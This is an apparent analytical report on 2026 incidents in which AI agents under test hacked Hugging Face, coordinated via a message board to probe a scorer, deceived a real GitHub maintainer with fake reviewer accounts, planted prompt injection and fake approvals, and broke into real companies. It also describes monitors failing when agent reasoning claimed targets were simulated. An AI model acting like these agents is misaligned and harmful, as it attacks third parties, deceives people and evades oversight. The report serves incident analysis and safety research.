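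OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought from one training run that contributed to the research model and found that such behaviour became more common as training went on. Agents increasingly probed and exploited computer systems they were not supposed to touch. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about equally frequent, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were meant to keep separate, rose sharply. The increases alone do not prove that rewards caused the behaviour, since the model was probably also becoming more capable. Individual cases in which agents broke the rules and received a reward for it make the reward explanation much stronger. No outsider has checked these findings, because OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave training out of the independent investigation.

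Impossible tasks gave the agents occasion to act on these habits. No model has produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. Those tasks were therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as the others ((0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47). ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible using the assigned flaw. That is more than 22%, perhaps because models sometimes found correct flags by other routes.

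In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra argues that the agents' hacking was not just a response to being given a hacking test. She points out that an agent with an impossible biology task also broke out of its confinement. But the investigators could not repeat the experiment with other kinds of impossible task, because OpenAI had shut the research model down, and Cotra accepts that the subject of the test may have mattered too.

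The persistence of OpenAI's agents made things worse. They rarely gave up on impossible tasks, and OpenAI had let some of them reason for far longer than its products can. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and end up on the message board.

An agent that joined the board found other agents' requests, ready-made tools and an attack already under way. OpenAI had taught its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and thinks they went on to do the same through channels of their own. One agent admitted in its reasoning that breaking into outside systems went beyond the intended task, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Nearly all the agents were copies of one model with similar instructions, so what persuaded one was likely to persuade the rest. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra for the Dwarkesh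 Podcast, compares them to a single person acting many times over.

OpenAI calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is hard to reconcile with its own account. The combination may have been unusual, but each element was a normal part of how the company was developing its models. OpenAI admits that it cannot make sure every training task is solvable, it values persistence and teamwork, and its agents had been leaving one another notes since May.

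### What the agents were trying to achieve

At first, nearly everyone thought the agents were trying to get the test answers. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions and might not have considered this cheating. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

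OpenAI's August report gives the same explanation. It describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and treats the theft of answers as another form of reward hacking. It also mentions attempts to deceive automated graders, but does not present them as the reason for the break-in.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents were mainly interested in the scorer. They could already calculate their flags but lacked a way to make a flag look honestly earned. The investigators had AI tools sort the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one motive. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 wanted credentials or computing resources that might be useful to everyone. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about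 60% of the agents and getting solutions or records for roughly 30%.

The two explanations overlap, because a record of someone else's attempt might contain both an answer and a clue to how the scorer judged it. Many agents had no clear plan and joined in hoping to find something useful. But the explanation that emphasizes the scorer fits the order of events better, since the agents had their universal cheat more than two days before the break-in. It is also more worrying, because it means the agents were researching how to defeat the check on their work, not just stealing answers. The check was automated, though, and the investigators found little sign that agents were trying to deceive people.

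Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's systems). Wijk and colleagues searched a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts for such remarks and often found them. They saw no agent conclude that the attack was an intended part of the test. This is evidence against the suggestion made in July that the agents did not know they were doing anything wrong.

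The agents' moral objections rarely changed what they did. One agent called the activity malicious and refused to take part. Another decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen access. A third proposed to the board that it email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset. An agent there vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security, and no email was sent. The attack continued despite these objections. In all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered warning a human, and none in which an agent did so.

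These findings rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues used it to search and summarise the transcripts, which were far too long for three people to read. It made mistakes and was often biased towards the agent it was describing, and the investigators admit that they might not have noticed if it had misled them on purpose. They had no time to check the counts of motives in detail. The quotations and the order of events are more reliable than the percentages.

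OpenAI also set the terms of the independent investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions without a note. During their first two visits, the investigators had transcripts covering only about 30% of the relevant activity. They understood how the agents' large projects worked only on the third visit, when OpenAI provided transcripts of nearly all of it. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The reader wanted companies to give neutral investigators the kind of access that American aviation accident investigators have, and suggested legislation for the most serious incidents.

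### What the case refutes

The attack refutes the unqualified claim that AI systems cannot go rogue. Breaking into a company is consequential, and OpenAI had not asked the agents to do it. Its instructions limited each agent to one flaw in one program. The records show what the agents did and that some of them knew the limits. Newport and others deny that text from a language model can reveal an intention, but the definition of going rogue does not require intention.

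The attack also disproves the claim that today's AI has never gone rogue. The agents were taking a test, but Hugging Face's servers, customers and private data were real.

The case does little to refute the claim that released products do not behave this way. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, and agents running on it used stolen credentials and ran code on Hugging Face's systems. But these agents ran in OpenAI's test set-up with the hacking filters off, and the company argues that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the attack. OpenAI never meant to release the model that was mainly responsible.

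The case also does not refute the claim that AI cannot yet cause a catastrophe. Hugging Face removed the agents within about two days of their first success, and OpenAI began stopping the runs within hours of the alarm on 19 July. That is far from loss of control as Bengio and colleagues use the term.

It is harder to say whether this was a rogue deployment. OpenAI had started the agents and knew they were running, but it did not know that 1,200 of them were working together or that some were controlling another company's servers. That comes close to METR's definition. In May, METR had judged that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from a company that was actively investigating. The July attack is consistent with that judgement, but the condition that the company be actively investigating mattered a great deal, because responders had found an earlier message board in June and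 had not seen a reason to stop the run.

### How close it came to a takeover

In a personal opinion post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra went further than the report she had helped to write. She compared the attack with the reward hacks known six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test so that its code would pass. She wrote that July's events seemed "more than 50% of the way" from those hacks to a complete takeover by AI.

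Cotra used the 50% figure to describe how far agents' behaviour had moved in half a year in several respects, including how many of them acted together, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-term their unwanted goals were, and how much they deceived. No agreed scale exists for any of these respects, so the figure expresses an expert's alarm and cannot be checked as a measurement. It is not a probability, and she did not mean that a takeover had nearly happened in July.

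On 30 August, after readers asked what she meant, she explained that another jump of the same size could lead agents to try hard to keep a hidden rogue deployment going inside an AI company. She thinks they will probably be able to establish one within six months, by the end of February 2027. She considers it plausible that the agents could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of how it develops AI. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the same systems.

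One reader of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum listed possible routes to a takeover, from a robot coup to biological weapons, and doubted that most of them would be available within six months. Another correctly replied that Cotra's six months applied only to the first step, the hidden deployment, so her forecast is more modest than the headline figure makes it seem. A third wondered whether "rogue agency" was the right description for a system that was simply trying very hard to finish its task. This reader may well be right about the cause, but that is not reassuring, since trying very hard was enough to produce the attack.

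In *Why Hugging Face worries me*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) expresses worry about the agents' teamwork and argues that AI systems are better at coordinating than people and much faster. The speed is clear from the records, but the agents' skill at coordinating is more doubtful. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that impersonated one another by accident, raised false alarms and made confident predictions that turned out to be wrong. Agents on the board achieved things that one working alone probably could not have. But they never found a general way past the scorer in the period studied, and they spent much of their effort trying to defeat a check that did not exist.

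Cotra takes most comfort from the fact that the agents hardly thought about people. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, she notes that the agents of 19 July were so conspicuous after taking over part of OpenAI's systems that the company quickly shut them down. She doubts that this carelessness will last. The agents planned around an automated scorer because they had read about one, and she thinks they would probably have put the same effort into fooling human reviewers if the paper had described those.

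## The UK AI Security Institute's 122 test runs

Two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, an agent in an AISI test spent more than a day trying to trick the people behind a small open-source project into accepting malicious code. AISI's *Incident Report* of 4 August 2026 covers the events of 25 to 28 July. In a longer technical report, which the software security company Socket quotes in *UK Cyber Test*, AISI wrote that it had never before seen unprompted deception "of this severity" aimed at a real person.

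### How AISI set up the test

AISI wanted to compare an existing cyber range with a new one, so it ran seven models on the two simulated networks a total of 122 times. In each run, an agent had to solve a hacking challenge, such as retrieving a protected piece of data. A virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer, kept each agent away from AISI's other systems.

AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and because a skilled human attacker would have it. It also turned off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most that the models could do. It never told the agents what they must not do online, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in its summary of the technical report. AISI explains that such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training.

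So no agent had to break out of a sandbox to reach the outside world, and AISI found no attempts to break out. Willison (2026) found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets, given the open connection and the missing filters.

### The attempt on a software maintainer

GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code. Anyone can propose a change to a public project there by opening a "pull request", and the project's maintainer decides whether to accept it. If a maintainer accepts malicious code, it can reach everyone who installs the software. Security experts call this a supply-chain attack.

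An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 chose this method. Willison reproduces a diagram of the episode from the technical report. The agent searched GitHub for words related to its task and found a project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It opened a pull request that looked like a fix for a crash but contained malicious code. To get the change accepted, it emailed both maintainers under invented names and sent five file transfers. It also filed a bug report containing a prompt injection, an instruction meant to manipulate any AI coding assistant that reads it. It then left a fake automated message to convince the next AI agent that the change had already been approved.

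Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the pull request contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent replied that nothing in its change downloaded or ran anything. It then used a second account to pose as another reviewer who had found the code clean, and thanked that account for the "independent verification". A summary of the agent's reasoning shows it planned to delay the second post by a few minutes "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and considered coming back under a new identity. The maintainer refused the change. The whole sequence took 34.5 hours.

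The attack came closer to working than the refusal suggests. One suspicious user ran the malicious code to see what it did, briefly giving the agent access to an environment the user had isolated as a precaution. AISI found no resulting harm but concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

AISI found out because the agent had used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor. Staff found the pull request and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Until then, nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. "You just don't test without monitoring," Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American in *AI agents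 went rogue again*.

AISI groups the most significant behaviour into four kinds. Three appear in the maintainer case: the supply-chain attack, the messages and files sent to real people, and the instructions planted for other AI systems. The fourth is cooperation between agents that AISI was testing separately. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used these.

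The main new behavior was lying to people. According to the cybersecurity news site The Record, AISI pointed out that the deception METR had documented earlier targeted automated graders.

### Counting runs instead of actions

AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions, but most came from one agent's sustained effort, so dividing 19 by 122 to get a rate of 16% would be misleading. The number of runs in which anything went wrong is a better measure. There were ten such runs, and one used GPT-5.6 Sol. If each run used a single model, the other nine used Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that figure.

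| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The overall figure of 8% mostly reflects how many runs AISI gave each model. The figures for individual models are also rough. If the runs were independent, Mythos 5's true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 36%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from a fraction of 1% to about 15%. The difference between the two is still unlikely to be due to chance. If both had the same true rate, results at least this skewed towards Mythos 5 would occur less than 2% of the time.

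### What 44 clean runs prove

The five other models did nothing unauthorised in 44 runs. That sounds reassuring, and a short calculation shows how reassuring it is.

Suppose that a model takes an unauthorised action in a share *p* of its runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* runs in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

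(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 44 runs, it gives 3/44, or about 7%.

So 44 clean runs are compatible with a model that goes wrong about once in every 15 attempts. A bound of 1% requires the 300 clean runs mentioned earlier, and a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000. The calculation shows that if the true rate were above 7%, 44 clean runs would occur less than 5% of the time. It does not show a 95% probability that the true rate is below 7%.

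The bound also applies only to the average rate across the five models, which averaged fewer than nine runs each. For a single model with nine clean runs, the upper bound is 28% (1 − 0.05^(1/9) ≈ 0.28), which is higher than the rate AISI observed in Mythos 5. A model as prone to this behaviour as Mythos 5 would have nine clean runs about 12% of the time (0.79⁹ ≈ 0.12), so the record can't show that any particular one of the five behaves better than Mythos 5. It is much stronger evidence about the group, because if all five were as prone as Mythos 5, the chance of 44 clean runs would be about 1 in 30,000.

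### Why the runs were not independent

All of these figures depend on the assumption that no run affects another. In AISI's test, later agents found and used the accounts and instructions that earlier ones had left on GitHub, an opportunity the first agents lacked. Some runs also shared a faulty prompt, which gave them a common reason to go wrong.

When runs tend to go right or wrong together, each extra run adds less information. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs in each linked group and ρ is the correlation within a group, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Suppose, for illustration, that the 44 clean runs formed four groups of 11 with a correlation of 0.3. They would count as only 11 independent runs (44 ÷ (1 + 10 × 0.3) = 11), and the upper bound would rise from 7% to 24%. With a correlation of 1, they would count as only four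 runs, and the upper bound would be about 53%.

Links between runs also make Mythos 5's nine bad runs harder to interpret. Some of those agents might have stayed within the test if an earlier agent had not left them an invitation, in which case 21% overstates how often Mythos 5 starts such behaviour unaided. But a company that runs thousands of agents on the open internet can't keep them apart either, so a rate that includes other agents' influence may be more useful to it.

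A clean record also means little if the agents had no opportunity to misbehave. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has scanned about 40,000 transcripts of its past tests for similar behaviour. If the scan found none, the rule of three would put the rate of such behaviour below 0.01%. But AISI says it already restricted network access in all its other tests, so many of those agents probably could not have emailed a stranger.

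### How far AISI's explanations go

According to AISI, the agents did all this to complete the task. They were persistent, and the challenge was hard. In a number of runs, AISI had made it harder by misconfiguring the prompt, which led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope. The open connection then gave it a way to do so.

The faulty prompt probably mattered, since OpenAI agents also faced impossible tasks before they attacked Hugging Face. But AISI says the prompt does not fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent took a forbidden route even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

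The open connection and the missing filters explain how the agents could reach strangers, but not why some of them did. AISI used permissive settings in all 122 runs, and in 112 of them the agents did nothing that it classed as unauthorised. The difference between models needs another explanation, and their training is an obvious candidate.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's later test of whether the agents simply needed a rule. When a long run produces more text than a model can take in, the harness replaces the older part with a summary and the model continues from there. The researchers recreated the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator supplied the results of the model's commands so that nothing reached the real internet.

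In one version, they added 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. When they then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in 3 of 25 runs. An explicit ban in AISI's original instructions would probably have prevented much of the trouble, though not reliably all of it. The experiment may understate how well a ban works, because it put the ban in a summary of earlier work, and an operator would normally put it in the main instructions.

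Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gave Scientific American a simpler explanation: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind such incidents. Her explanation fits the agents' general approach, but fits the invented reviewer less well, because AISI had asked the agents to attack a simulated network and said nothing about deceiving anyone.

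AISI urges caution because it saw only a small number of events, under very specific conditions. It also says that the public cannot get these models in the configuration it tested. For Mythos 5, however, that configuration is closer to real use than this suggests. According to iTnews, Anthropic offers the model only to invited customers, for defensive security work, and without the filters built into its public counterpart, Fable 5. Those customers presumably give it clearer instructions and watch it more closely than AISI did.

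### Whether the agent knew that its targets were real

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the maintainers as "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. In August, AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and described the evidence as mixed. If the agent sincerely believed that the maintainers were not real, the attack looks more like an error than disregard for a limit.

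To examine how Mythos 5 reached its conclusion, Järviniemi and colleagues repeatedly asked it whether the maintainer was real. They found 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, which it took to be bait. Many human programmers keep such a file because they use these assistants. In 34%, it argued that the challenge had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was fake, although Anthropic had deployed the model in June 2026.

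Every one of these bad arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and that conclusion allowed the attack to continue. Mythos 5 made them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this pattern "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish a task, but they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

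The model's actions also did not match its answers. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when the researchers asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it went on attacking just as often as before. Five other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a similar but smaller gap, which depended partly on how the researchers worded the question.

The summaries in the original run used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, so the agent kept restarting from a false description. This is some evidence that it made an honest mistake. The researchers removed those words before their experiments, and Mythos 5 still attacked. This suggests that the wording was not the main cause, though it may have made the original agent more confident.

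Whether the agent went rogue depends on what AISI would have allowed, not on what the agent believed, and AISI stopped every run once it found the malicious pull request. The agent's beliefs matter more for catching future cases. In the spring, METR had counted models' readable reasoning among the AI companies' defences, but a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may let an attack through if the agent has convinced itself that the victim is fictional.

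### Eight models in 100 simulated challenges

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether the July behaviour was limited to one model and one test. Each challenge had a specified target, and each run began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as the maintainer of an unrelated project. The developers' filters were off, as they had been in July.

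| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Mythos 5 again did worst, and again much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. Since these runs could not influence one another through GitHub, the difference between the two models in July was probably not just due to agents influencing one another. The percentages do not carry over to ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to resemble the conditions that had produced the incident.

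The rule of three applies to both zeros. Counting every run separately, it gives upper bounds of 0.6% for GPT-5.5 and 1% for Opus 5.5. But the researchers ran each scenario five times with GPT-5.5 and three times with Opus 5.5, and repeats of the same scenario probably tend to have similar outcomes. If each scenario counts only once, the bound is about 3% for both models.

When GPT-5.5 did not go through with an attack, its reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles, like those that stopped Mythos 5 in some runs when it could not create an email or GitHub account. A more capable model or an easier target might remove those obstacles. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, which is more encouraging. But Anthropic's newer models also suspected that they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of its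 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the newer models have become better behaved or better at recognising tests.

GPT-6 Astra is hard to judge for a related reason. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning correctly described its command results as fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. Its attacks still went beyond its assigned task, and Mythos 5 had described its surroundings as fake just as readily when they were real.

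### The missing outside review

So far, the main investigators have been AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which made the model. They shared findings, and each published its own analysis on 23 October. Although AISI has been frank about its mistakes, and Anthropic notes that open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, neither organisation is neutral.

In August, AISI said it intended METR to carry out an independent review. By October, AISI was sharing the transcripts and access that METR would need, according to Järviniemi and colleagues. METR does not appear to have published the review by early December 2026. With all 122 transcripts, METR could work out how many of the nine Mythos 5 agents went beyond the test unprompted and how many were following instructions that an earlier agent had left on GitHub. Anthropic has a separate arrangement to share transcripts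 of its own incidents with METR.

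## Anthropic's incidents and the argument that the tests were at fault

Anthropic's agents got internet access by mistake, unlike AISI's, which were connected on purpose. On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) puts most of the blame on how the company and a contractor set up the tests. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that this explanation had been too generous to its models.

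Meta has also disclosed that its models reached real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

### Four break-ins

Each of Anthropic's tests was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into another machine and find a hidden piece of data. Irregular, the security company that also assessed GPT-6 Astra, provided the test environment. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also set no limits on where a model could look. Anthropic had switched off the filters and monitoring that come with its products, but the models still had their safety training.

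Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching the records of 141,006 test runs. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in records the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target | How the attack ended |
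|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Cut off its own target by accident, then broke into another organisation's systems and read one person's data | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target; in one run, downloaded user data and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise | It lost access |
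| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down after 24 hours, then broke into an unrelated company's system | Simulated, until it recognised a real company's name | It stopped by itself |

The Mythos 5 run worries Anthropic most. In the fictional company's files, the model found instructions telling new staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It planned to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site most Python packages come from, and wait for the target to install it. Early on, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet it could see was fake, partly because the clock showed 2026, the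 same bad argument it used in AISI's test.

Publishing the software took most of the run. Mythos 5 needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it needed a phone number to get an email address. It looked for a free number, tried and failed to find money to buy one, and then found an email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The software was online for less than an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that check new software for malware.

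### What the faulty set-up explains

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Others argue more broadly, as Higgins did about OpenAI's tests, that such incidents show nothing about released products, because the models were told to hack, had reason to think that everything they found was part of the exercise, and ran without the usual safeguards, and a customer's agent works under none of these conditions.

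Much of this argument is right. The ABC News headline *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) is misleading, because the models did not have to defeat any barrier to get out. They found an open route to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited security flaws to reach it. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

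The wording of the prompts probably made things worse. If a model believes the statement "You do not have internet access", it has a reason to treat a real website as a fake one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still make sense if the connection turns out to be open. It also asks them to check beforehand that the task can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a way around it.

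Some of the models also had no good way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 recognised that its task had become impossible and tried to end it with a command, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept the run going. The model tried to give up seven more times. In a later experiment, Anthropic reran the internal research model from shortly after its target had shut down and told it that it could abandon a broken task without penalty. It gave up within four turns every time. A working way to quit might therefore have prevented at least one of the break-ins.

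The incidents were also rare. Six of the 141,006 runs in the first search, or about 1 in 23,500, led to a break-in. But this rate is a poor guide to how a model behaves when it has an opportunity, because many of those runs may have given the model no reason to look beyond its assigned target.

### What it does not explain

A faulty test set-up can give a model the opportunity to do harm, but whether the model takes it also depends on the model. In September, Anthropic tested this by giving Mythos 5 and other models the transcript of the original Mythos 5 run, up to the point where Mythos 5 committed itself to publishing the malicious software. Each model had the same misleading prompt and the same open connection, and the researchers recorded whether it went ahead on its next turn. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of attempts, the newer Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Opus 5 in all of them.

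Newer models did not always do better. When Anthropic gave it the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back at the point where that model had begun attacking its target's neighbours. The tests also covered only one turn, and the newer models were continuing another model's work. But if the set-up alone determined what happened, changing the model should have made little difference.

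Anthropic's July explanation also depended on what the models believed. If Mythos 5 really believed that PyPI was simulated, it was attacking what it took to be a practice target. Anthropic inferred this belief from the model's chain of thought, and has since said that it should not have made such strong claims from that evidence.

To test the explanation, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of each command from the run, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems, so the model could recognise the evidence. During the run, when it had a task to finish, Mythos 5 had clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions.

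They also added signs that the internet was real and reran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to the plan. The share of runs in which it acknowledged in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went on acting outside the test in about 45% of runs, as before. So for most of the attack, the model may have used the false belief that the target wasn't real more to justify its behaviour than as a reason for it.

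Mythos 5 did respond to plain statements. When the researchers added a line saying that the site was on the public internet, the model never published the software there, though in 22% of attempts it looked for a simulated site to use instead. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped it immediately 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since then. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. The effect is a problem for anyone relying on an instruction given at the start of a job, because these runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

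Opus 4.7 is a different problem, because it knew it was attacking a real company but assumed the company had agreed to take part. In reruns, it acted against the company's site about 69% of the time, and adding a record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data. An explicit ban in the user's instructions cut the rate to zero. A clearer prompt would therefore probably have stopped Opus 4.7, which supports the argument that the tests were at fault. But when the researchers asked the model who had authorised the attack, it always conceded that nobody had. It could have reached that conclusion by itself, but in the reruns it raised the question only 1.5% of the time.

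In July, Anthropic took some comfort from its most recent model having stopped by itself. The September reruns weakened that comfort. The internal research model backed off in only 5.5% of runs within ten actions of the moment when it recognised a real company. It might have stopped in more of them if the runs had continued, since it would have had many more chances, but its good behaviour in July may still have owed a lot to luck.

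In these experiments, the researchers continued transcripts that already contained hours of attacks, another Claude model invented the results of new commands, and AI graders classified most of the answers. These limits make the individual percentages less reliable than the comparisons, since any bias in a grader should affect both sides of a comparison. Anthropic revised its own conclusion in a way that made its models look worse, which is a reason to take the revision seriously. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently but does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026.

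### How training affected the choice

Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it did identify one of its own decisions as a mistake. It had trained two versions of the model, only one of them on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure. The other version also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. Employees found it much more usable, and its safety scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the impossible tasks probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

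A simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack offers more evidence that training matters. Anthropic gave its models an impossible hacking task and a simulated message board where other agents had left instructions for attacking a fake Hugging Face. None of the eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that the researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38% of its runs. At least in this scenario, a faulty test alone was not enough to make the released models attack.

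### Whether product safeguards would have worked

People who blame the tests can still argue that a product's safeguards would have stopped the models. The best evidence for that comes from OpenAI. After the Hugging Face attack, the company examined how its models behaved with the harness and instructions it uses in its products, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Its system for reviewing agents' actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the recorded attempts that OpenAI tested.

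That is a large effect, and it fits the finding that clear bans worked on Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7. But OpenAI's findings are preliminary, and the company sells the products. It also made the findings after the attack, when it knew what sort of behaviour its safeguards had to catch, and the next incident may involve different behaviour.

Anthropic ran similar checks on the three incidents it studied most closely. The filters against hacking in Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5, would have blocked all three almost immediately, because the prompt described a hacking exercise. A prompt to sort invoices would not set them off, even if the agent then went too far, so Anthropic also had the filters score the models' actions without the prompt. They flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, and a single flag is enough to end a session, so the filters look strong against open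 hacking.

Other safeguards did less well. Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a reviewing system can refuse an agent's actions. It would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because the attack looked like an ordinary exercise. Anthropic also has a monitor that reads records of its models' work afterward. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions, the monitor flagged about half.

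Invited customers use Mythos 5 without the filters against hacking, so the "safeguards off" condition is how the product normally runs for them.

The behaviour also appeared outside hacking tasks. Anthropic built simulated jobs in software engineering, data engineering and system maintenance that a model could not finish without crossing the boundary of its sandbox. Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59% and Opus 5 in 15%, while Mythos 5.1 never did. An automated tester was trying to provoke the models, so these rates are probably much higher than a customer would see. The differences between models still suggest that Anthropic has reduced the problem in its newest ones.

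### What a hundredfold reduction leaves

Suppose an agent with no safeguards compromises a system in 1 run out of 100, and the product's harness and instructions reduce that rate a hundredfold, to 1 in 10,000. Over a million comparable runs, the number of cases would fall from 10,000 to 100.

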